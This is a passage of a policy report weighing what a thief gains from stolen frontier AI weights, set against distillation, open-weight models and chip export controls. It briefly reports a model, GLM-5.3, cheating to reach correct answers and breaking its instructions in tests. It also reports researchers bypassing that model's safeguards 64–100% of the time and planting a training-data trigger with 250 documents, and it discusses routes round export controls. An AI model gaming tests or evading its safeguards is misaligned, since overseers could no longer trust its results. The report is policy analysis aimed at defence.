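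Billions of tokens is not much text for a campaign by six companies. One of DeepSeek's decode servers could generate ten billion in about eight days, and ten GB300 servers running Kimi K3 could do it in about a month. Yet the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. If the agencies are even partly right, a modest amount of output from a better model is very valuable to a company that can train large models of its own.

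It is hard to judge how much the campaigns contributed, because the advisory gives no token counts for most companies and no measure of how much the data improved their models. Its dates are also puzzling. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. R1 and V3 also first came out before most of the models on the list. DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3 may explain some of the mismatch.

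Moonshot AI had faced a similar accusation in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot AI's team, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

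Xia's reply argues well against the claim that Moonshot AI built the whole model from Fable's outputs, but it doesn't rule out a late round of training on them. About 105 sessions, each writing 68 tokens a second, could produce 4.3 billion tokens in a week. The final stage of R1's training took only about 80 hours, so collecting the outputs and training on them in two weeks would be tight but possible.

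China's commerce ministry rejected the September advisory's accusations as groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions.

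In October, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and sanctioned five Chinese companies over the Ding case. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected to both measures and asked the United States to revoke them.

### What weights add to purchased answers

A company that can buy billions of tokens through accounts has less need of stolen weights for distillation. Price is a small obstacle, since at the $50 per million output tokens that CloudZero lists for GPT-6 Astra, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $215,000 and 33 billion about $1.7 million. But the weights provide several things that an account usually doesn't.

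A thief can read the probability that the model calculates for every token in its vocabulary before it writes each token. A customer normally sees only the token that the model picked. If the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a customer sees one of the words and would have to repeat the request many times to estimate the split, while a thief can read all three numbers at once.

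In training, if *q*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v*, the usual penalty when the teacher writes token *y* is −log *q*(*y*). With the teacher's full probabilities *p*(*v*), the penalty becomes

*−Σ p(v) log q(v)*

This is the average of the usual penalty over all the tokens the teacher might have written. The student therefore learns the same thing from a less noisy signal and should need fewer examples. The benefit is small where the teacher gives one token nearly all the probability, and harder to obtain if the student divides text into tokens differently from the teacher.

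Hidden reasoning probably matters more. Developers often show customers only a summary of the steps a model writes before its answer, but those steps are a large part of what a student model learns from. DeepSeek's code examples averaged 7,436 tokens, compared with 1,420 for its general ones, many of which needed little or no reasoning. The US agencies list extracting reasoning among the Chinese companies' advanced tactics. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenAI's models condensed long sessions. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another and might have made distillation cheaper. A thief with the weights doesn't need such a flaw, because the reasoning appears on their own machine.

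The thief also can't lose access. The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could do more damage than a ban, because a company that failed to notice them would train its next model on bad data. A thief running the weights gets unaltered answers and can generate data on subjects that the developer's safeguards would block.

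Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have used ordinary paid access to recover the embedding matrices (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) of some OpenAI models. These matrices are a tiny part of a model's weights, and the experts who contributed to an earlier RAND report on securing weights disagreed widely about how plausible such attacks were. If a company can already buy enough of a model's answers to distill it, having the weights would mostly make distillation easier and more reliable. The weights would make a much bigger difference if the developer had never sold access to the model.

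## What a thief gains over models anyone can download

Anyone who can run a stolen model can also run an open-weight one. Ten servers that could hold a stolen copy of Claude could probably hold Kimi K3 just as well, and engineers have already tuned the public software for serving it. The theft is therefore worth only the difference:

*gain from theft = value with the stolen model − value with the best alternative*

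More chips don't necessarily increase a stolen model's advantage over downloadable ones, because they help with either model. The earlier server counts for spying, hacking and weapons advice are based on open-weight models.

The best alternative to stealing a model is usually to download one, but sometimes it is an account with the closed model's developer. A Chinese agency might also be able to ask DeepSeek or Moonshot AI for an unpublished model.

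An intelligence service needs a specific model if it wants to measure a rival's unreleased model or practise attacks privately on the one a foreign ministry uses. For most other uses, the thief's gain depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones measure the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this using Artificial Analysis's general index of AI ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

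The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put V4 Pro and the older GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in July, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

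Public tests probably overstate how good open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. This may be because the public questions overlap with the training data. If Raschka's three-month gap needed the same correction, about four months, the real gap would be about seven months.

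Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that in October Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro only three points below the best American model overall and ranked a DeepSeek model second on cybersecurity. Closed models sometimes refuse hacking tasks, which may have lowered their scores on that test, but a thief's copy wouldn't have that handicap.

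The same lag in months can also mean a larger or smaller gap in ability, because closed models improve faster at some times than at others. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag on its general index at four months, or eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and, by 11 November, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic's public models had gained eight points in about ten weeks, so a three-month lag in December may mean a bigger difference in ability than it did in the spring.

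### Tasks with a threshold

A model that scores only a few points higher on an index than models anyone can download may still be worth stealing for someone with only a few important tasks. That person cares less about the model's average score than about whether it can do those tasks at all, since a spy, for example, can't use an attack that is only mostly finished.

The clearest evidence comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's counterpart to AISI. In one test, ExploitBench, a model is given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and has to turn each one into an attack. It gets credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is AISI's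 simulated company network. The table's American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

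The American models scored a little over twice as high as Kimi K3 on ExploitBench overall. They achieved the outcome an attacker most wants about half the time, while Kimi K3 never did. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so the results in the right-hand column are closer to what a thief would get than to what a customer gets.

Kimi K3 may be able to do it despite scoring zero out of 41. A model with a true success rate of 7% would score zero about one time in 20. If that rate applied to every flaw, a small fleet could make the about 14 attempts needed for each success. But Jorgensen and colleagues found that each task has its own threshold, which suggests that many of the repeated attempts would fail at the same point.

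On the simulated network, extra attempts would help more. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts, while a model that succeeds six times in ten has a slightly higher chance in three. If each attempt used the full 100 million tokens, with the same mix of reading and writing as in SemiAnalysis's recordings, eight GB300s running Kimi K3 could make 22 attempts in about seven hours, not counting the time the tools took. If unfamiliar software made the stolen model six times slower to run, it would complete the network only as often per day as the downloadable one.

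A real company, unlike the simulated one, might notice the first few failed attempts and block the way in before the 22nd, so a higher success rate per attempt matters more against a real company than in the test.

Open-weight models may cross these thresholds within months. Two months after the Kimi K3 test, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI found something similar in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026). They had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Working from a published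 fix is easier than finding a flaw without one.

GLM-5.3 is also less dependable than those successes suggest. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which the model carried out multi-stage attacks but, in separate tests, broke its instructions. A small unit using it would have to spend some of its limited staff time checking its work.

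### How long the advantage lasts

If open-weight models keep catching up, a stolen model is better than a free one only for a while. Roughly:

*months of advantage = lag + months from the theft to the model's public release*

For hacking, with downloadable models six to seven months behind, a thief who copies a model two months before its release stays ahead for eight or nine months. If the theft happens after release, the lead is the lag minus the time the model has been on sale, so copying a model that has been on sale for half a year gains almost nothing.

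A small fleet can do a lot in that time. About five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its post about GLM-5.3. If Mythos Preview ran as fast as Kimi K3, ten GB300 servers could have repeated Anthropic's OpenBSD search about 240 times in those months, or completed more than 40 projects the size of the HAWK attack.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers can download something equally good. A thief who copies a model before its release takes away most of that time, and might start searching for flaws before many defenders do.

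A weapons programme works more slowly, so a temporary lead helps it less. If open-weight models catch up in seven months, a laboratory that waits for them would use a somewhat worse model for only seven months of a ten-year programme. A thief would have to steal again to stay ahead.

Nevo pointed out that an old stolen model can still be used to do one terrible thing, but by then a model anyone can download may be able to do it too. In that case, the theft would bring the harm forward by some months, which could still be very serious if defenders needed that time.

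This depends on companies continuing to publish their best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, downloadable models would fall further behind the frontier and stolen weights would become more valuable.

The estimates also leave out models that developers keep private. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of what it could do, and the models that found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography were also unreleased. A thief who runs only a few copies would most want models like these. Outsiders can't measure how far open-weight models trail them, but the gap is probably larger than the published estimates.

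### Work that a free model does well enough

For much of a spy agency's work, such as translating ordinary messages or summarising long reports, it matters little whether the agency uses a stolen frontier model or one anyone can download. The stolen model might make fewer mistakes, but few of the mistakes it avoided would have changed what the agency did next.

The same is true of much routine programming. Mozilla estimates that at any given time, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can, a lag of 4.4 months. It concludes that either kind of model is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and its estimate counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the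 coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

Some crimes may need much less than a frontier model. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing needed to repeat known disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, which are old accelerators that export controls don't cover, would be enough for any of them. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that such small models are good enough for every campaign. If they aren't, criminals could use a larger open-weight model long before they needed a stolen one.

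A downloadable model may also need less hardware than the stolen one. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro. These prices include the seller's profit, so the difference in hardware use is probably smaller than 45 to one. Even so, a thief with ten servers might sensibly run V4 Pro for routine work and save the stolen model for hard tasks.

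A thief's gain in weapons advice is harder to estimate. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, later than any model in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Anyone with a server can therefore probably now get whatever help those models gave novices. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models do.

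A stolen 2026 model might still help a state laboratory in ways that no downloadable model can. Anthropic was less sure than before that Mythos 5 could not replace rare weapons experts. If the newest closed models are close to replacing them, a lead of a few months could matter for weapons too. However, no published test compares open and closed models on this kind of work.

### Buying access instead

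A group that wants the closed model itself can try to rent it, and the barriers are fairly weak. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

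A low-volume user needs far less than that. At 2,000 questions a day, the weapons laboratory in the earlier example would take about 40 years to reach 29 million exchanges. A small group should therefore find it easier than a distiller to get enough access and to hide among ordinary customers. State hackers already get access this way. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' own security analyses show state-associated groups using AI tools in their operations.

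However, using an account exposes the work to the model's developer. The laboratory's questions would reveal to an American company which calculations the laboratory's experts couldn't do and which of their tests had failed. An intelligence service would give the company its intercepted messages and its list of targets. A reseller can hide who is paying, but the developer still receives the questions, and the reseller may be able to read them too.

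The developer can also refuse to help. Classifiers block some dangerous requests, and a customer who keeps rewording blocked requests is likely to attract attention. In June, OpenAI suspended users connected to Alibaba over suspected distillation. The same month, Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos to comply with a US government order, and restored it on 1 July. An agency relying on those models would have lost access in the middle of its work. Puri argues that account shutdowns make models that run offline more attractive to people with bad intentions.

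Downloaded models avoid these problems, as stolen ones do. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's remaining safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

A careful agency could ask a commercial model to explain public source code, without revealing whom it planned to attack, and do the secret work on an open-weight model. The Chinese military unit that trained its own model on GPT-3.5's summaries did something similar.

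This division fails when the hardest part of the work is also the secret part, as when an analyst has to interpret a minister's coded messages or an engineer has to explain a failed weapons test. It also fails when the developer's safeguards block the hardest part, as they are likely to do when someone is building a new attack. Stolen weights add the most in these cases, since a free model may not be good enough and an account is too exposed or too restricted.

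Even then, a Chinese agency might have doubts about using an American model. Lohn describes China's incentives to steal one as mixed. China blocks American AI services, and its leaders may fear that a foreign model carries its designers' views or hidden triggers. Researchers have shown that 250 documents in the training data can be enough to plant a trigger. With a Chinese model, the agency can at least question the engineers who built it.

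## Chip export controls and the small buyer

An agency needs accelerators to run a model, whether the model is stolen or downloaded. The United States has been trying to limit China's supply of these chips since October 2022. Officials' and analysts' reasons for the limits have changed over the years, but very few of those reasons concern a buyer who wants only 80 chips.

### From training to deployment

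When the Commerce Department announced the first controls, it said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Designing a weapon and advising a commander are both low-volume uses, so the department was partly concerned with the kind of user this report covers. But the rules restricted the fastest chips, which matter most to someone building a supercomputer or training a large model.

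ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a late 2024 interview with Lennart Heim, then at RAND, and Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor history *Chip War*, shows the argument for chip export controls changing. Heim recalled that frontier AI wasn't really part of the discussion in 2022 and entered it only in 2023. The 2024 revision extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in which an accelerator holds a model's weights. Heim thought this would probably hurt running models more than training them, though the official documents didn't give that as the reason.

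Heim disagreed with the many people who thought DeepSeek had proved the chip export controls a failure by producing a model nearly as good as OpenAI's. The 2022 rules had set their limits badly, which let NVIDIA sell China the H800 until regulators closed the gap a year later. Heim also said that controls affect how many chips a country has in the long run and don't immediately stop anyone from training a model. A system of that time used around 20,000 chips, which a determined buyer could probably still find. He suggested that the more important question might be whether China would have enough chips to run the models once large numbers of people started using them.

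Heim's examples all involve volume. A country short of chips might serve one million users instead of ten million. It would then collect less data and revenue, and have less to spend on chips for the next round of training. A country with ten times its rival's computing power would in effect have ten times as many AI "employees" doing research. The host, Jordan Schneider, added that reasoning models strengthen the case for controls because each answer takes more computing.

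Miller said that export controls have a clear security purpose if they are meant to stop a country from training a particular dangerous system. If they are meant to limit the infrastructure for running a model for a million different purposes, Miller said, the argument "becomes more about productivity and less about discrete national security use cases". Heim answered that it depends, and later added that many applications need less computing but "still factor into national security concerns".

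Given these remarks, the deployment-scale argument mostly doesn't apply to a thief running only a few copies. Heim gave AI agents as an example of a light application, which seems strange now that one agent job can overload a server. Even so, the earlier estimates for targeted intelligence work and a spying campaign against 30 companies, both done largely by agents, ranged from a fraction of a server to about ten servers.

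Another of Heim's remarks goes too far in the opposite direction, claiming that someone who gets hold of a weights file can "reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs entirely". This is true only of the chips used in training. Heim was right, however, that leaks of this kind undermine export controls.

Somala asked the US government to ban the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to stay within the limits on sales to China. The H20 is much slower than an H100 at arithmetic, but it has more memory (96 GB against 80 GB) and reads it faster, so it produces up to 20% more tokens a second on some inference work. Somala also argued for acting early, because a chip bought for inference stays useful for years after it becomes too slow for training.

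Most of these points make the controls less effective against a small buyer. Chips that China bought before a ban will keep running models long after it. Somala also cites an Alibaba researcher who said that many of China's supposed 10,000-chip clusters are really collections of disconnected machines. Although nobody can train a frontier model on such machines, ten of them could run a stolen one.

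### What China could legally buy in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, scores chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In January, BIS (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it now judges those applications case by case. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, while faster chips such as the B300 remain off limits.

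BIS capped chip sales to China at half the volume the manufacturer ships to American customers, excluded military users, and required checks on anyone who would use the chips remotely.

The US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 in April 2025 and said three months later that it would grant licences. The H20 falls well below both January limits, so a licence for it should be no harder to get than one for the H200.

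In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but that hardly any chips had arrived. Beijing added to the delay by requiring its own import licences. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company was understood to have US permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

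Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter. By mid-November it was no longer shipping them and its forecast included no further sales, although the rule permitting such sales was still in force.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, seems to have pushed licensing staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* attributes this to three people with knowledge of the matter.

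At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that one quarter's sales come to about 80,000 accelerators, enough for a thousand fleets of 80. An army or spy agency can't apply for a licence itself, but a company could buy 10,000 H200s for its data centres and quietly reserve 80 of them, or 0.8%, for a government customer. Heim said a regulator would want to know where exported chips are, who is using them and what for, and that each of these is harder to find out than the one before.

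### Smuggled chips and Huawei's output

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. Data centre owners often measure capacity by electrical power. If each accelerator uses two kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is about 750,000 accelerators.

In public trade data, China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures but an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply a price of $350,000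 to $450,000 per machine, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, enough for about 27,500 servers at $400,000 each.

The total could be far off, because SemiAnalysis sells more detailed versions of these data and an average price doesn't distinguish smuggled machines from licensed ones. But even if the true number were a hundredth of the estimate, China would still have 7,500 smuggled accelerators, enough for more than 90 small fleets.

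NVIDIA no longer disputes that some chips got past export controls. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted this to Congress after 11 hours of questioning but maintained that the company hadn't known. Senators from both parties returned to the subject on 3 December, when they asked about NVIDIA's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

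China also makes accelerators. Somala reports that Huawei planned to produce 100,000 Ascend 910Cs and 300,000 older 910Bs in 2025, but the company has had trouble with quality and supply. Heim says an outside firm took a 910B apart and found that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had probably made its main component, in breach of US rules. That suggests Huawei's Chinese supplier couldn't make enough of them.

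| Accelerators | Rough number | Small fleets of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| H20s made in 2024, most of them probably for China | 1 million | 12,500 |
| Restricted NVIDIA chips in China, converted from SemiAnalysis's estimate | 750,000 | 9,400 |
| Huawei's planned 910B and 910C output for 2025 | 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Licensed NVIDIA sales in one quarter of 2026 | 80,000 | 1,000 |

The rows mix plans, estimates and sales, so their total would mean little. Even the smallest figure is a thousand times what a small fleet needs.

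Weaker chips do mean more servers. A server with eight 96 GB H20s has under 0.8 TB of memory, so V4 Pro would need two servers and Kimi K3 three. A fleet of ten could hold five copies of V4 Pro or three of Kimi K3. The 20 weapons experts who needed about six H200 servers during working hours would need ten or eleven with the 910C, if DeepSeek's figure of 60% of an H100's performance for that chip carries over. That is right at the limit of a small fleet, so the laboratory could add a server or leave some questions to run overnight.

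### Who goes short

In November 2026, chips were getting scarcer in China. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million on the black market. Prices like that are good evidence that the controls cost Chinese companies a lot of money. A company that wants 20,000 accelerators has to pay the higher price for every one or go without.

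A government can supply its own agencies first. If controls cut China's chip supply in half, the least favoured users would go without, perhaps a start-up or a provincial chatbot operator. An intelligence service that needs 80 chips would run short only if the country had almost none. So premise 3 of the deployment-scale argument, that controls limit how many accelerators the thief can get, can be true of China as a whole without affecting the one agency that has the stolen weights.

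Suppose the agency had to smuggle its chips in anyway. If a rack holds only one eight-chip server, ten would cost $28 million. If customs officers seize a fraction *q* of shipments and the buyer loses the money each time, the expected cost of *N* servers at price *p* is

*Np / (1 − q)*

Ten servers would cost $56 million if half of all shipments were seized, and $280 million if nine in ten were. Developing a leading model costs about as much as the higher figure, so enforcement that good would remove much of the saving from theft, though it would probably not stop a large state. These estimates are somewhat high, because the black-market price presumably already covers the smugglers' losses.

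Finding the chips afterwards would be hard. At two kilowatts per chip, 80 accelerators draw about 160 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 130 American homes. Analysts can spot a giant data centre from its power lines and cooling equipment, but the ten servers holding these accelerators would fit in a room of an existing building.

Tighter export controls can even increase the supply of chips available to a small buyer. Nanos and colleagues write that after the latest restrictions, data centre operators in South-East Asia with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their NVIDIA chips. Most buyers will be legitimate, but a sudden market in used servers also makes it easier for someone to buy ten without explaining why.

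### Renting chips in another country

A thief can rent chips through the cloud instead of owning them. An engineer in Beijing can use an H100 in Europe as easily as one in the same building. Heim used to ask job candidates how they would get around export controls if they were China, and was surprised at how few mentioned cloud computing.

For years, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that nobody was allowed to ship to it. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Buying the chips for a foreign branch, however, required a licence. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance from June that the licence requirement applies to companies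 based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever they take delivery.

BIS partly closed the rental route on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, at one data centre or several linked ones.

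Eighty H200s have a combined TPP of less than 1.7 million, at most a seventh of the threshold. NVIDIA's advertised speeds imply a TPP of about 60,000 for a B300, so a data centre could provide 200 B300s, or 25 servers, before it reached the threshold. That is enough for two and a half small fleets of B300s, the best chips in the earlier single-server tests.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. Wiley describes it as applying to computing provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If regulators count a data centre's Chinese customers together, the rule would cover a thief who rented ten servers at a site with many other Chinese tenants. The thief could instead use a site with few Chinese tenants, or rent through a company registered elsewhere, since the rule depends on what the supplier knows.

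The same rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS suspects that chips leak from these countries to China. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving their Chinese customers. Downing reports that NVIDIA itself now holds overseas cloud partners to a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. These measures should make it harder to assemble tens of thousands of chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that a large gap remains, because a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

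Secrecy is the better reason for a thief not to rent chips, because the weights and everything the model reads and writes would sit on a stranger's machines. An intelligence service that wouldn't send intercepted messages to OpenAI probably wouldn't send them to rented machines in a Malaysian data centre either. Hacking units might worry less, because they often work from machines rented under false names and could keep the stolen model on one set of servers while launching attacks from another.

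### Whether China's military needs NVIDIA

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN in July 2025 that the United States needn't worry about China's military using NVIDIA's products, because the military couldn't rely on a supply that Washington might cut off at any time, and China already had plenty of computing power. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. It also reports the opposite view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Each man would profit from the policy he recommends, since NVIDIA sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

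Supporters of export controls can answer Huang with purchasing records. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology of what the Chinese military buys, identified 97 individual AI chips in public purchase records. American companies, including NVIDIA, Intel and Xilinx, had designed nearly all of them. The researchers found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies.

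The study shows that a military may buy chips from a supplier it can't depend on, if they are the best available. It is weaker evidence about today, because the purchases predate the controls, public records leave out secret purchases, and Huawei's chips have improved since. The later contracts that Cheung and Lau examined included a large one for a company that mainly uses Huawei chips. Some of the 97 were also programmable chips of a kind used in radar and signal processing, which would be of little use for running a large language model.

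Ninety-seven chips is hardly more than a small fleet, but the researchers thought that many worth a policy study because of what a military might do with them.

Neither side's argument suggests that export controls could stop China's military from running a few copies of a stolen model. If Huang is right, it can already do so on Chinese chips, and if the critics are right, it wants American chips and has found ways to buy them. The two sides disagree about whether selling China another 100,000 chips would make its military or its AI industry much stronger. The critics have a reasonable case on this, because most of those chips would go to industry, where the number of chips matters.

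### Small states and criminal groups

Unlike most other possible thieves, China can draw on a large stock of chips. A small country under a US arms embargo has no chipmaker like Huawei and no company like ByteDance from which to borrow 80 accelerators, so it would have to smuggle in every server or persuade a friendly country to supply them. Export controls probably work best against such a buyer, because each purchase is a separate risk and few people in the country may be able to keep the machines running.

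Money is unlikely to be the obstacle even for North Korea, which the FBI blamed for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Ten B300 servers at the black-market price would cost less than 2% of that. A country able to break into a well-guarded AI company would also have people who know how to run a front company.

Many other states can buy whatever chips they like. The November rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries that the US government regards as security or diversion risks. Heim gave the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples of countries that need licences but are not under an arms embargo. A government outside these groups can order ten servers openly, for about $4 million at the average price in the trade figures, and its spy agency can run anything on them. If a government is in one of these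 groups, it can apply for a licence on behalf of a university or a hospital, and the application would look ordinary.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* proposed a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It exempted small orders to most countries outside the arms-embargoed group. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, another Wiley alert, gives the limit as a TPP of 26.9 million per buyer per year and describes such amounts as posing no significant risk to national security. The limit is enough for 16 small fleets of H200s a year.

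The exemption suited a rule aimed at large clusters, but it would also have let a buyer with stolen weights buy chips without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of the framework.

Criminal groups are even harder to reach with country-based rules. A gang can register a company wherever servers are easiest to buy, or rent servers by the hour. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used in its accounts, one eight-chip server costs about $380 a day and a small fleet about $1.4 million a year. Newer chips cost more, but a successful ransomware gang could afford either a server or a small fleet. A careful cloud company might turn away a customer with false papers, which is probably a more useful barrier against criminals than any export limit, but the gang could go to a less careful company.

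Among these buyers, only poor or isolated states have serious trouble getting chips. For the rest, and especially for criminals, the hard part is getting the model's weights.

### The June 2026 order on Claude Mythos and Fable

The licence requirement for foreign users that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos and Claude Fable until 1 July restricted use of the models directly. Foreigners needed a licence regardless of how many questions they wanted to ask or how many accelerators they owned, so the requirement covered the low-volume users whom chip limits mostly miss. It also covered people in allied countries who posed no particular danger, which makes a control like this hard to keep in place for long.

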